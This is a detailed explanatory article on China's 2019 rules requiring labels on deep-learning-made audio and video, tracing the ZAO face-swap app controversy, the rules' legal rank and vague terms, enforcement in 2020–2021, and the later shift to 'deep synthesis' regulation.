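# China's 2019 rules requiring labels on deepfake audio and video

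## Face-swap videos and Chinese law before November 2019

The Provisions on the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services are a set of nineteen Chinese rules for websites and apps where people make and share audio and video. Three government agencies signed them on 18 November 2019 and published them on 29 November, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11, which has drawn most of the attention, requires a conspicuous label on non-authentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, and bans using such technologies for false news.

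The agencies wrote the provisions in a year when face-swapping in China went from a hobbyist's skill to something anyone could do with a selfie. By the summer of 2019, Chinese officials had already addressed face forgery in one draft text and provided for labels on machine-generated writing in another.

### From trained hobbyists to a single selfie

A deepfake is a realistic audio clip, image or video made or altered with deep learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on examples. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, it comes from the username of a Reddit poster who in late 2017 put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films.

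To make an early face swap, a person typically collected many pictures of both people, trained a network on them for hours or days on a powerful graphics card, and then had the network redraw one face with the other's pose and expression, frame by frame. A hobbyist surnamed Xiao, who posted as "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥), made China's first famous deepfake this way in February 2019. He replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of Yang Mi, one of the country's biggest stars, in clips from the 1994 television series *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*. Sixth Tone's *Chinese ‘Deepfake’ Creator Says Videos Meant to Educate Public* dates the upload to the video site Bilibili to mid-February, while Zhang (2019), in *'Face-changed' images cause stir online*, gives 25 February.

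Within days the clips had spread across Chinese social media. A hashtag about Xiao's public explanation passed 240 million views on the microblogging site Weibo. Yang Mi's official fan club called the swap an infringement of privacy that could lead to more harassment of women. Xiao apologised and, by Sheehan's account, took the video down within two days, though copies kept circulating. Xiao defended the clips as a loyal fan's technical exercise, made with no thought of profit, and said few people had the skills and hardware to make such things.

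The fan club's worry was fair. The South China Morning Post later reported that fake celebrity pornography was for sale in China, including a video with Yang Mi's face on a nude body. The point about skills and hardware was true for only six months.

### ZAO

On Friday 30 August 2019, a subsidiary of Momo, best known for its dating app, released ZAO. Users uploaded one portrait, picked a film or television scene, and within seconds saw their own face on Leonardo DiCaprio or Marilyn Monroe. According to MIT Technology Review, the app used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The magazine considered the use of a single photo, and the speed and smoothness of the result, a real advance. Users needed only a smartphone and a Chinese phone number, according to *Deepfake App Zao Makes You a Movie Star* (Newcomb, 2019).

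ZAO's servers reached capacity on launch day. Zhang (2019) reported in *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules to Ease Users' Data Privacy* that the app became the top free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store within two days. The analytics company App Annie soon ranked it first among all free apps in China.

People then read the user agreement, which, in the wording TechNode published, gave ZAO "completely free, irrevocable, perpetual, transferrable, and re-licensable rights" over whatever users uploaded or made. Users left so many bad reviews that the app's store rating fell from 4.6 to 1.9 out of 5. Some also feared that a leaked face could be used to unlock their payment accounts, but the payment service Alipay denied this. Momo dropped the clause over that first weekend. WeChat, the messaging app much of China uses to share links, stopped opening links to ZAO. Mo and Qian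 (2019), in *WeChat Blocks Viral Face-Swapping App Zao*, found that the links no longer worked by Sunday 1 September, while TechNode dates the block to Monday and reports that WeChat cited security risks.

On Tuesday 3 September regulators summoned Momo. They appear to have been from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms and the technology industry. China Daily's *Experts* (2019) and Bloomberg's *Momo Slides After China Launches Probe Into Viral Face-Swap App* (2019) both name the ministry, and Shine's *Protect privacy of users, app firms told* reports an order from the ministry's website. CGTN's *Deepfake app ZAO incurs inquiry from Beijing* (2019) attributes the meeting to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, apparently by mistake, since it quotes the same order from the ministry's Weibo account.

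The ministry told Momo to collect personal data lawfully, revise its user agreements, protect users' information, assess the security of new technologies and keep fraudsters from using the app. Momo promised to comply, and said ZAO did not store facial data and would delete users' information when they closed their accounts. Its shares fell 6.6%. The order and Momo's response dealt almost entirely with what a company could do with its users' faces, and published accounts of the order include no requirement to label the clips as fake.

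### The three agencies

The CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism, and the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA) signed the 2019 provisions, but the industry ministry did not. Under Article 3, each of the three signatories supervises online audio and video within its own remit.

The CAC dates from 2014 and is both a government office and a Communist Party office, which Sheehan calls "one organization with two nameplates". It has always mainly handled online content, though it has since expanded into cybersecurity and data. The culture ministry licenses commercial online culture, such as music and streamed performances. The NRTA supervises broadcasting and online audiovisual programmes. In 2018 it permanently banned a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its remit also covers doctored television dramas. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 9): China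 Cracks Down on Improper AI-Altered Videos* (2026) describes an NRTA campaign against AI-altered dramas and heroic figures in which platforms removed more than 23,000 videos in a month.

The signatories regulated content and culture, and only one of them also dealt with data protection, the main issue in the ZAO complaint.

### Why the rank of a text matters

Chinese legal texts come in ranks, and under the Administrative Penalty Law the rank of a text decides which penalties its authors can create. As that law stood in 2019, the scheme was roughly this:

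| Rank | Who issues it | Example | New penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The national legislature or its standing committee | Cybersecurity Law | Any, including detention |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Measures on internet information services | Any that do not restrict personal freedom |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and some other central agencies | 2022 deep synthesis rules | Warnings and limited fines |
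| Normative document (规范性文件) | Government bodies at many levels, often by notice | 2019 provisions | None |

A 1996 State Council notice capped the fines that a ministry could create by departmental rule at 30,000 yuan, a small sum for a company like Momo.

A reader can usually tell departmental rules from normative documents, the two lower ranks, by how they were issued. Departmental rules appear as numbered orders signed by the agencies' heads. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the later rules on deep synthesis, appeared this way as Order No. 12. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), the Chinese text of the 2019 provisions, instead opens with a notice to provincial offices. That is the form of a normative document, despite the word "provisions" in the title, and the issuing agencies could not use it to create a new fine for a missing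 label.

The 2019 provisions had to rely on older texts for their legal basis and penalties. Article 1 names five: the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council's measures on internet information services, and departmental rules on online news, online culture and online audiovisual programmes. Under Article 18, violators are punished according to those same texts. Each of the three agencies that signed the provisions had a rule from its own field on the list.

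### What already applied

Before ZAO appeared, the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, already required services that let people publish information to check their users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who would not identify themselves. A company that ignored an order to comply, or whose breach was serious, risked a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and even the closure of its site. Article 8 of the 2019 provisions repeats the duty for audio and video and lists a mobile number among the accepted proofs of identity. Registration helps the police find the maker of a clip, but it does not help viewers judge whether the clip is real.

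In November 2018, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security introduced a second duty, requiring security assessments for online services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, including short video and live streaming. Providers had to assess the risks themselves, or hire someone to do so, and file a report with the authorities before launching such a service or adding such a function. They had to repeat the assessment when a new technology or a jump in the number of users greatly changed the service's capacity to influence people. In 2019 it was debatable whether this duty covered an app that put users into film scenes. By March 2021, regulators were pressing for assessments of face-swapping more generally in talks with 11 companies, according to CGTN's *Chinese regulators talk with Alibaba, Tencent on internet deepfakes* (2021).

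Chinese law offered little protection to people whose faces were swapped into videos. When the Yang Mi clips spread, China had no rule specific to deepfakes, as the South China Morning Post's *China is waking up to the problem of deepfakes* pointed out, although a Chinese lawyer thought that the general rights to one's image and reputation might apply. But under the old civil law, the image right prohibited using a person's likeness without consent only if the user sought a profit, and Xiao had denied seeking one.

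### The drafts of spring 2019

Legislators moved to close this gap in the law within two months. China was assembling its first Civil Code, and on 20 April 2019 the standing committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, took up a revised draft of the part on personal rights. Cao (2019) reported in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* that the draft would bar organisations and individuals from using technology to distort another person's picture or mimic their voice. Shen Chunyao, the legislator who presented it, said that "some authorities" had asked for the change because misuse of AI harmed national security and the public interest as well as people's portrait rights.

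These amendments became law with the Civil Code, which the NPC passed on 28 May 2020 and which took effect on 1 January 2021, a year after the audio and video provisions. Sheehan writes that the legislature formally adopted them in June 2019, but the NPC Constitution and Law Committee's *全国人民代表大会宪法和法律委员会关于《民法典各分编（草案）》修改情况和《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》编纂情况的汇报* (2019), a progress report that Shen delivered on 23 December, still treats the whole Code as a draft.

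The final wording is in Article 1019, which *旧法与民法典草案、民法典草案与民法典变动对比* (2020) compares with the old rule. Nobody may infringe another person's likeness by defacing it or by forging it with information technology, and, with some exceptions, nobody may make, use or publish a likeness without consent. Infringement no longer depends on whether the likeness was used for profit. As private law, the article gives the person in the video a claim against whoever made or spread it, but it does not require anyone to tell the audience anything.

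A labeling requirement appeared in a different draft, the data security measures that the CAC published for public comment on 28 May 2019. Under Article 24, as worded in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), network operators who used AI or similar technology to "automatically synthesize news articles, blog posts, forum posts, comments" and the like would have had to mark the result clearly with the word "synthesized" (合成). The article would also have banned automatic synthesis meant to seek benefits or to harm other people's interests.

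The draft data measures' label requirement was a clear precursor of the one in the November 2019 provisions, with two differences. First, the draft listed only kinds of writing. The list ended in "etc.", so one could argue that it covered video, but the drafters evidently had text-writing bots in mind. Second, the draft put the duty on network operators, defined as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. It would not have applied to an ordinary user like Xiao, whereas the 2019 provisions required users to label too. The data measures were still a draft when the provisions came out.

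### The CAC's committee, and how much ZAO explains

The CAC had also begun to ask for technical advice. According to Sheehan, the only source for this episode, in early 2019 it tasked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance with setting up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" (网信技术委员会). The alliance is a state-backed body of companies, universities and government institutes. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee. Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck that the alliance put online in 2020. The committee worked on recommendation algorithms, the use of AI to detect illegal content, and deepfakes. On deepfakes, it concentrated on gathering information and building detection tools.

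It is unclear how much of this reached the 2019 provisions. The committee began asking companies for descriptions of their deepfake and detection software only in January 2020, when the provisions were already in force. But the commission shows that the CAC had identified deepfakes as a problem some months before ZAO.

Sheehan describes the provisions as "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over ZAO. They were signed eighty days after the app's launch, which leaves time for such a response. Sheehan adds that journalists had questioned the CAC's deputy director about regulating the app, and that the CAC reposted on its website an analysis praising it for meeting the public's urgent demands. Sheehan also complains that the text is vague, which would fit with haste. Still, the link is an inference from timing and circumstance, and Sheehan claims only that it is likely.

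The official explanation from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is much broader. In *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a set of questions and answers that accompanied the provisions, an unnamed official noted that 759 million people in China watched video online and said that "deepfakes" were concentrating and amplifying existing risks to political, national and public security. The official did not mention ZAO, but this proves little about whether the app prompted the rules, because an agency has reasons not to admit that it rushed out rules because of an app.

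ZAO probably influenced the timing of the provisions more than their content. The CAC had proposed a label for synthetic material three months before the app was released, and in April officials were already citing national security as a reason to act against face-swapping. ZAO's users were angry about a contract that took permanent rights over their faces, but none of the nineteen articles deals specifically with what an app may do with uploaded faces.

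## What the 2019 provisions require

The 2019 provisions apply to individuals and organisations that offer the public a service for making, publishing or spreading audio and video online, and to those that use one. Since the definition in Article 2 includes making audio and video, a face-swapping app like ZAO appears to be a provider even if its users post their clips elsewhere.

In its published questions and answers, the CAC said that 608 million people in China used online music and 759 million watched video. It warned that the growth of these services had brought risks of illegal content and violations of people's rights. The official answering the questions said the provisions would clarify the responsibilities of platforms and the companies that supply their technology. Most of the duties fall on platforms.

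Articles 8 and 9 apply whatever technology a person uses. Article 8 requires the real-name checks already required by the Cybersecurity Law. Article 9 bans content that other laws and regulations prohibit, even if it is labelled. This includes incitement to subversion, online rumours, pornography, and material that infringes someone's reputation, likeness, privacy or intellectual property.

### Assessment, label and the ban on false news

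Article 10 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment when it uses deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology to launch an audio or video service with "media attributes or social mobilisation functions" (媒体属性或者社会动员功能). The same applies when it adds or changes such a function. The article sets no procedure and refers to "relevant state provisions", presumably the 2018 assessment rules. Those rules list the kinds of service they cover, but the 2019 provisions do not explain "media attributes". An app that has no public feed and only returns a finished clip to its user might fall outside Article 10.

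Under Article 11, providers and users must conspicuously label any non-authentic audio-video information (非真实音视频信息) that they make, publish or spread using new technologies "based on deep learning, virtual reality and the like". Still images and machine-written articles need no label, although the CAC's draft data measures of May 2019 would have covered the articles. A real recording from which a neural network has removed background noise presumably needs no label either, because it is still authentic.

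The provisions do not define "non-authentic". It could mean anything that no camera or microphone recorded, in which case video games and cartoons made with these technologies would need labels. It could also mean only what an audience might mistake for a real recording. The choice of meaning matters for beauty filters. The South China Morning Post's *China issues new rules to clamp down on deepfake technologies* pointed out that phone users could already make their legs look longer or change the colour of their eyes, and a viewer may well take the result for real. Sheehan translates the term as "false", which suggests a rule about lies. China Justice Observer, a site on Chinese law, translates it as "unreal", which is closer, since the drafters used a different word (虚假) for false news.

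The provisions do not define "conspicuous" (显著) or prescribe the label's wording, size, position or duration. They give no method for labeling audio without video. They also put the same duty on the provider and the user without specifying which of them must add the label. It is unclear whether the duty applies to someone who only reposts a deepfake, since that person spreads the clip but has not used deep learning.

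The second paragraph of Article 11 bans providers and users from using the same technologies to make, publish or spread false news information (虚假新闻信息), even if it is labeled. The paragraph also requires anyone who reposts audio or video news to take it from outlets on the state's approved list, regardless of how the outlet made it. The provisions do not define news, but the 2017 rules on online news, which Article 1 names as a legal basis, define it as reports and commentary on public affairs, such as politics, the economy, military matters and diplomacy, and on sudden events in society. If that definition applies here, false news includes a fake clip about a bank failure but probably not one about an actor's divorce.

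### What platforms must do about their users

Article 12 requires platforms to deploy technology to identify both illegal and non-authentic audio and video. It does not set an accuracy standard or require platforms to check every upload before it appears. If a platform finds illegal content, it must stop transmitting it, remove it or take similar measures, prevent its spread, keep records and report to the authorities. If the content only lacks the label that Article 11 requires, the platform must stop transmitting it immediately and may resume once it has a conspicuous label.

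The provisions depend on detecting deepfakes, which was unreliable. A Europe-based AI researcher told TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) that detection "will always be an arms race", but that systematic labels could provide good examples for training detectors. The researcher also thought that the complaint channels required by Article 15 would help because people know the context of a clip, though such channels are expensive to run and easily overwhelmed.

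Article 13 requires platforms to set up a mechanism for rebutting rumours. When a platform finds that users have used false images, audio or video generated by deep learning, virtual reality or similar means to spread rumours, it must promptly take "appropriate" rebuttal measures and file the information with the authorities. This is the only article that mentions images. *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (Mok, 2020), an English digest for lawyers, mentions the rumour mechanism in its headline.

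Article 14 requires platforms to write compliance with the provisions into their user agreements. Platforms must warn users who break the rules, restrict their functions, suspend their updates or close their accounts, and must record and report these cases. Read literally, Article 14 would require a platform to report every user who forgets a label, even though Article 12 doesn't require a report about the unlabelled clip.

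### Five clips

Suppose a user puts a friend's face on the lead actor in a film comedy, with everyone's permission, and posts the clip on a short-video app without a label. If the clip is non-authentic, the user has broken Article 11, which has no exemption for humour. Once the platform finds the clip, it must stop showing it until it carries a label, and Article 14 calls for some action against the user, perhaps just a warning. It is unclear whether the clip is non-authentic, because the friend never acted in the film, but the film was already fiction and nobody would be fooled. If the test is whether the scene really happened, every film with deep-learning effects needs a label, but an obvious joke may not need one if the test is whether the audience could be deceived.

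The same clip can stay up if it is labeled. The user might reasonably put "face swap" in the caption, since nothing requires the label to be inside the picture. But another person could then download the clip and post it elsewhere without the caption, and the provisions do not ban removing labels. If the friend had not consented and the clip infringed the friend's right to their likeness, Article 9 would require the platform to remove the clip even if it was labeled.

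If a computer-generated newsreader falsely announces that a financially sound bank has failed, neither the user nor the platform may publish the video, even with "AI-generated" on screen throughout. Article 12 does not mention the ban on false news. Its removal duty covers content that laws and regulations prohibit, so to remove the video under that article, the platform would have to treat it as a rumour or some other illegal content. If the newsreader instead reads a true report from an approved outlet, the ban does not apply and the video needs only a label. It is less clear whether the ban covers a labelled parody of a newscast, because the provisions have no exemption for satire and do not specify whether an obvious joke can be false news.

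A user who posts a synthetic video of a dam bursting above a real town has spread a rumour and possibly false news, since a report of a sudden event counts as news under the 2017 rules. The provisions do not distinguish between the two. The platform must remove the video, keep records and report it under Article 12, then rebut the rumour and file the details under Article 13. Article 13 does not specify how to rebut it, so the platform could post a correction at the clip's old address or notify everyone who watched it. The user could also go to prison. Since 2015, people who invent a disaster and spread the story online have been punishable under China's Criminal Law if they seriously disturb public order, whether or not they used deep learning.

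Suppose someone uses ordinary editing software to cut the word "not" from a real speech by a mayor. The result may deceive more people than the face swap, but it needs no label because Article 11 covers only deep learning, virtual reality and similar new technology. For the same reason, Article 13 does not apply. The general bans on rumours and on damage to reputation still apply, so the platform must remove the clip if it is unlawful. Article 12 also requires platforms to have technology for identifying non-authentic material, regardless of how it was made. A platform might therefore have to look for edits like this one, but it has no duty to label misleading edits that are legal.

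### Penalties, and the form of a notice

Article 18 applies penalties from older laws and rules. It also lets police impose public security penalties, such as short detention, on anyone who breaks public security law. A person whose conduct amounts to a crime faces prosecution.

Officials would find it difficult to fine a platform for an unlabelled deepfake joke, because the penalty has to come from one of the older texts. The Cybersecurity Law, as it stood in 2020, allowed fines of up to 500,000 yuan for platforms that failed to stop content prohibited by laws or administrative regulations. That covers a disaster rumour or a pornographic face swap, but it does not obviously cover the joke, because the duty to label comes from the 2019 provisions, which are neither a law nor an administrative regulation.

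The agencies' notice, numbered 国信办通字〔2019〕3号, told provincial offices to carry out the provisions conscientiously. The CAC could have issued the provisions as an order, which is a stronger form. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, signed wider rules on online content as Order No. 5 on 15 December 2019, less than a month after the agencies signed the provisions. An order can set modest fines and carries more weight in court. Chinese judges refer to departmental rules, which are issued by order, when they review an official decision. But if a penalty is based on a normative document such as the 2019 provisions, a company that challenges the penalty can ask the court to examine whether the document is lawful.

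A notice can still change what companies do, because local officials learn from it what to look for, and few Chinese platforms would want to dispute its legal rank with the CAC. Article 14 also helps enforce the labeling requirement against ordinary users, since a platform can close an account for breach of contract without any official imposing a fine.

### Did China ban deepfakes?

Several English-language reports made the provisions sound much harsher than they are. Robitzki's *China Makes Deepfakes Illegal*, on the technology site Futurism, says below the headline that failing to disclose an AI-made fake "is now a criminal offense", but the article itself is closer to the Chinese text and describes a ban on making or sharing deepfakes without disclosure. The Japan Times (2019) reported that any use of AI or virtual reality needed a clear mark and that failure to follow the rules "could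 be considered a criminal offense". The Jakarta Post's *China bans fake news created with AI bots* (2019) repeated the point about a criminal offense and added that the CAC had given no details of punishments.

Article 11 allows deepfakes that are labeled, provided that they are not false news and break no other law. Article 18 ends with a standard clause in Chinese regulation under which conduct that already amounts to a crime is prosecuted. This clause does not make a missing label a crime, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's answer to a question about legal liability mentions only action by regulators under other laws.

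The labelling duty covers only non-authentic material, so the claim about "any use" of AI is also wrong. The South China Morning Post made a similar mistake when it reported that any content involving new technologies needed a label. TechNode was more careful, but it said platforms had to do the labelling and left out that users have the same duty.

### Speed and precision

California's governor signed a more exact labelling law on 3 October 2019. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) covered only deceptive media about a candidate, distributed knowingly or recklessly within 60 days of an election to hurt the candidate or mislead voters. A distributor could avoid the ban by showing the words "This video has been manipulated" throughout the video, in text at least as large as any other on screen. Satire was exempt, and candidates enforced the law by suing. The law was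 broader than the Chinese rule in one respect, because it applied to any intentional manipulation that a reasonable observer would believe, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019). It could therefore have covered an edited speech like the mayor's. The law was due to expire in 2023, but lawmakers have extended it, most recently until 2031, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026) reports.

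Sheehan's main criticism of the Chinese provisions is that "what the regulation gained in speed, it lost in specificity", both in the technologies it covered and in what it required of labels. The five clips support this criticism. A platform lawyer in January 2020 could not have told from the text whether a beauty filter or a parody needed a label, and the safe course would have been to label or remove far more than the agencies perhaps intended. Vague terms also let officials decide afterwards which clips were non-authentic.

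A definition would have helped, though it would not have settled every question. The European Union's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. That definition would probably exempt obvious jokes. Yet *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) finds that many of the hardest questions about labelling in Europe still concern thresholds, such as how much manipulation requires disclosure.

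Sheehan also gives the best defence of the Chinese approach, suggesting that the vagueness may have been intentional. Chinese regulators often rush out rules on a new technology and replace them when they prove inadequate. This lets officials try several measures and keep the ones that work, though it can look haphazard. In late 2019 nobody had much experience of labelling deepfakes, and a detailed standard might have suited face swaps and little else. TechNode expected detailed standards to follow. The lack of a dedicated fine strengthens this defence, because it reduced the risk to a company that misread the rules.

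But the defence works only if regulators watch what platforms do and learn from it, and they can learn little from a rule that nobody can clearly break. The rules were probably not so urgent, either. Jing Dong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told TechNode that China was "not facing any serious problems with deepfakes", but warned that they were becoming easier to make and more convincing. The warning is a good reason to have rules early, but the lack of serious problems suggests that the agencies could have spent a few more months defining "non-authentic".

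## Enforcement in 2020 and 2021, and the decision to write new rules

Little public information exists on how officials enforced the 2019 provisions in their first two years. Neither Sheehan's history of China's early AI rules nor Han Kun Law Offices' *深度合成技术合规篇* (2022), a compliance guide for companies that make virtual humans, mentions a fine, a court judgment or a prosecutors' lawsuit based on the provisions. Neither work is a count of cases, and local offices across China issue penalties that may get little publicity. Still, a law firm advising clients to label synthetic video would have had good reason to mention a company caught without a label.

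### Why so few cases are visible

This is partly because the penalties under Article 18 come from older laws, so a decision fining a platform over a deepfake might not cite the 2019 provisions.

Prosecutors and courts could also use stronger laws. In August 2022, police in Hangzhou found a man surnamed Yu selling pornographic face swaps online. He had started using the software in 2020 and charged 300 yuan for a five-minute custom video, according to the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024). One customer wanted a video with the face of a woman he secretly liked. Prosecutors brought what the newspaper calls China's first public-interest suit over AI face swaps that violate personal information. In 2023 the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered Yu to delete the data, apologise publicly and pay 60,000 yuan, and a criminal court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

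The newspaper and the judges it interviewed cite the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and two sets of AI rules that took effect in 2023. They don't mention the 2019 provisions, which were already in force when Yu was selling the videos. A label would have made no difference in this case, because the customers knew they were paying for fakes.

Companies do most of the everyday policing. Kong Xiangwen, a law lecturer, argues in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* that Chinese regulators lack the technology and staff to control illegal content directly, so they impose duties on platforms and leave them to write and enforce their own rules. Liu Quan (2025), in *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制*, calls penalties by platforms a basic means of platform governance. When a platform holds back an unlabelled clip or suspends the person who posted it, no court or government office publishes a decision. Article 14 of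 the 2019 provisions requires the platform to report such cases to regulators, but not to the public.

Platforms are rarely prosecuted in this field. Since 2015, a platform that ignores an official order to carry out its network security duties has risked criminal liability, but one that corrects the problem when told to does not commit the offence. Courts have applied this offence so seldom that scholars call it a "zombie clause", as Cheng Yiqiao (2026) reports in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*.

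But the CAC does publicise some penalties. BusinessLIVE's *China clamps down on livestreaming apps* (2020) reports that in June 2020 it named ten livestreaming apps, including ByteDance's Xigua and the Tencent-backed Bilibili, and stopped some of them from signing up new users or updating their main channels. The 2019 provisions also cover live video, but the reported offence was "vulgar and other problematic content". The contrast suggests that unlabelled deepfakes were a low priority that year.

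ChinaTalk's *China is leaving the west behind in regulating deepfakes* reaches a similar view by looking at the platforms. In 2020, fraudsters used deepfakes to convince elderly women that they were in online relationships with celebrities. Platforms had detection software, as the provisions required, but still needed people to check the results. ChinaTalk guesses that platforms gave these checks less attention than they gave to finding pornography and violence, where the rules were stricter. The pandemic probably mattered as well. It reached China's cities within weeks of the provisions taking effect, and Sheehan writes that it dramatically slowed regulators' work on deepfakes in the first half of 2020.

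ChinaTalk also reports that China banned the face-swapping app Reface in 2020, after people abroad used it to put Xi Jinping's face on other bodies. It does not give a legal basis for the ban. Article 11 would have been an odd basis for a ban, since the remedy for a missing label is to stop the clip until someone adds the label.

Platforms may have labelled or removed many clips without telling anyone, so none of this shows that they ignored the labelling duty. But private compliance sets no precedent, and a company unsure whether a beauty filter made a video "non-authentic" had no published decision to consult.

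### Eleven companies and a missing assessment

The main known action against deepfakes in these two years came on 18 March 2021, when the CAC announced that it and the Ministry of Public Security had summoned 11 companies. A summons (约谈) is a formal meeting at which a Chinese regulator tells a company to correct its conduct, often without a fine. The talks concerned audio-chat apps and apps that used deepfake technology.

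The list included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou, Xiaomi and the livestreaming company Inke. Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021) also names the operator of Quyan, a photo-editing app with a face-swapping feature. Some of Quyan's users had made viral clips with the faces of politicians and celebrities.

Apple Daily's *Chinese regulators to meet tech and web firms over security threats* (2021) names a different face-swap app, Avatarify. According to Global Times' *Chinese regulator summons major internet platforms for talks on content authenticity* (2021), Avatarify had more than 1.5 million downloads before it disappeared from Apple's Chinese store on 2 March over privacy concerns. Global Times uses Avatarify as an example of the technology and does not list it among the companies summoned, so Apple Daily may have confused the two apps.

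Regulators objected that the apps had "yet to fulfill safety assessment procedures", in the words of Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021). They told the companies to carry out the assessments and close any security loopholes they found. The companies also had to assess future services and functions that could "mobilize society" and send the reports to the government, according to Malay Mail's *China regulators held talks with Alibaba, Tencent, nine others on ‘deepfake’ tech* (2021). The CAC promised more inspections, but press accounts of its notice do not mention fines or labels.

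The news reports are vague about the notice's legal basis. Apple Daily and *China summons technology firms over voice software security* in The Republic report that the notice urged companies to comply with cybersecurity laws. Caixin quotes two phrases from it, "properties of public opinion" and "capacity for social mobilization", which echo the 2018 security assessment rules that DigiChina translated. None of these reports mentions the 2019 provisions.

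Article 10 of the provisions repeats the assessment duty, but only for new technology such as deep learning, which an ordinary audio chat room does not need. The 2018 rules list chat rooms and short video by name, so they could cover both kinds of product. The CAC could have done the same without the 2019 provisions.

### Clubhouse and disguised voices

Audio chat was on the agenda because of Clubhouse, an American app in which people join live spoken discussions. In early 2021, users in mainland China could briefly reach it without special software, and many discussed the detention camps in Xinjiang, independence for Hong Kong and relations with Taiwan. China blocked the app in early February.

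Chinese companies hurried to copy Clubhouse. Inke released Duihuaba ("Let's Chat"), which had a very similar design. Kuaishou launched an invitation-only app called Feichuan, Xiaomi turned its old Mi Talk app into an audio service for professionals, and ByteDance was reportedly working on a version too. The CAC had just seen what people might discuss in such audio rooms, and it now faced several domestic apps whose makers had not filed assessments.

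Radio Free Asia's *China Clamps Down on Software Used to Disguise Voiceprints* offers a more specific explanation. Some people in China kept using Clubhouse after the block and digitally altered their voices so that the authorities could not identify them. On this reading, the regulators were really targeting voice-changing software, which they officially called "deepfake" technology. This would explain why one notice dealt with both audio chat and deepfakes.

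The evidence for this theory is weak, though. Radio Free Asia quotes the notice as calling for assessments of voice-based social software and of "new technologies and apps", but the words about changing a voiceprint are outside the quotation marks and appear to be the outlet's own. The theory also doesn't account for Quyan, which changed faces. Disguised voices may well have worried the police ministry, but the simpler explanation is that two new kinds of app had become popular within a few weeks of each other and neither had gone through the required assessment.

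Wu Qiang, a Chinese political scientist, told Apple Daily that new apps were a potential threat to the government, especially with the Communist Party's centenary approaching. He said the government had to be able to control all public discourse to keep the party politically safe.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

New rules were already on the way by the time of the summons. The CAC had started adding to the 2019 provisions before they took effect. In December 2019 it issued the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which divide online content into positive, negative and illegal categories. Platforms must use their recommendation systems to promote positive content, resist negative content and keep out illegal content, and must intervene manually in lists of hot topics. The rules also forbid people to use deep learning or virtual reality for activities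 that are already illegal, but they do not add a labelling requirement.

In May 2020, Tencent Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the company behind WeChat, published a report on AI-generated content. According to Sheehan, the institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all such content, because the word stigmatised a technology with many legitimate uses. He writes that it proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead and described uses in entertainment, education and health care.

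The report acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American, European and Chinese rules. But it argued that deep synthesis would not "erode truth in society", and warned governments against regulating in a hurry. Tencent stood to gain from this advice because it owned streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games. Sheehan nevertheless considers the report well researched and "deep synthesis" the more accurate term.

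Chinese state media had never used the term before the report appeared. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. It is unclear how the CAC came to use it. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy discussions. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired, because regulators also adopted its broad scope, which included machine-written text and image enhancement. If so, the broader scope also gave them a reason to write new rules, since the labelling duty in the 2019 provisions covers only audio and video.

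In December 2020, less than a year after the 2019 provisions took effect, the Communist Party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. Among its many legislative tasks, the outline calls for internet rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deepfakes," the older word, which the committee was still using. Sheehan credits the inclusion of both subjects to the CAC, which had spent several years establishing itself as their regulator. The CAC had chosen to regulate deepfakes on its own initiative, and now the party leadership had assigned it the task.

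### The label returns with a fine

The rules on algorithmic recommendation came first. The CAC and three other agencies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms as well as those that rank or recommend content, and two of their articles repeat duties from the 2019 rules.

Article 13 forbids providers from generating false news or spreading news from outlets that are not on the state's approved list. The August 2021 draft did not include this article. DigiChina points out that it parallels Article 11 of the 2019 provisions. Unlike Article 13, Article 11 also binds users.

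Article 9 requires a provider that discovers algorithmically generated or synthetic information without a conspicuous label to add one before continuing to transmit the information. Article 12 of the 2019 provisions had set much the same requirement for non-authentic audio and video. The new wording is not limited to audio and video, and it covers material based only on how it was made, so a platform no longer had to decide whether a face swap in an obvious comedy was "non-authentic". But a literal reading could require a label on a great deal of harmless material.

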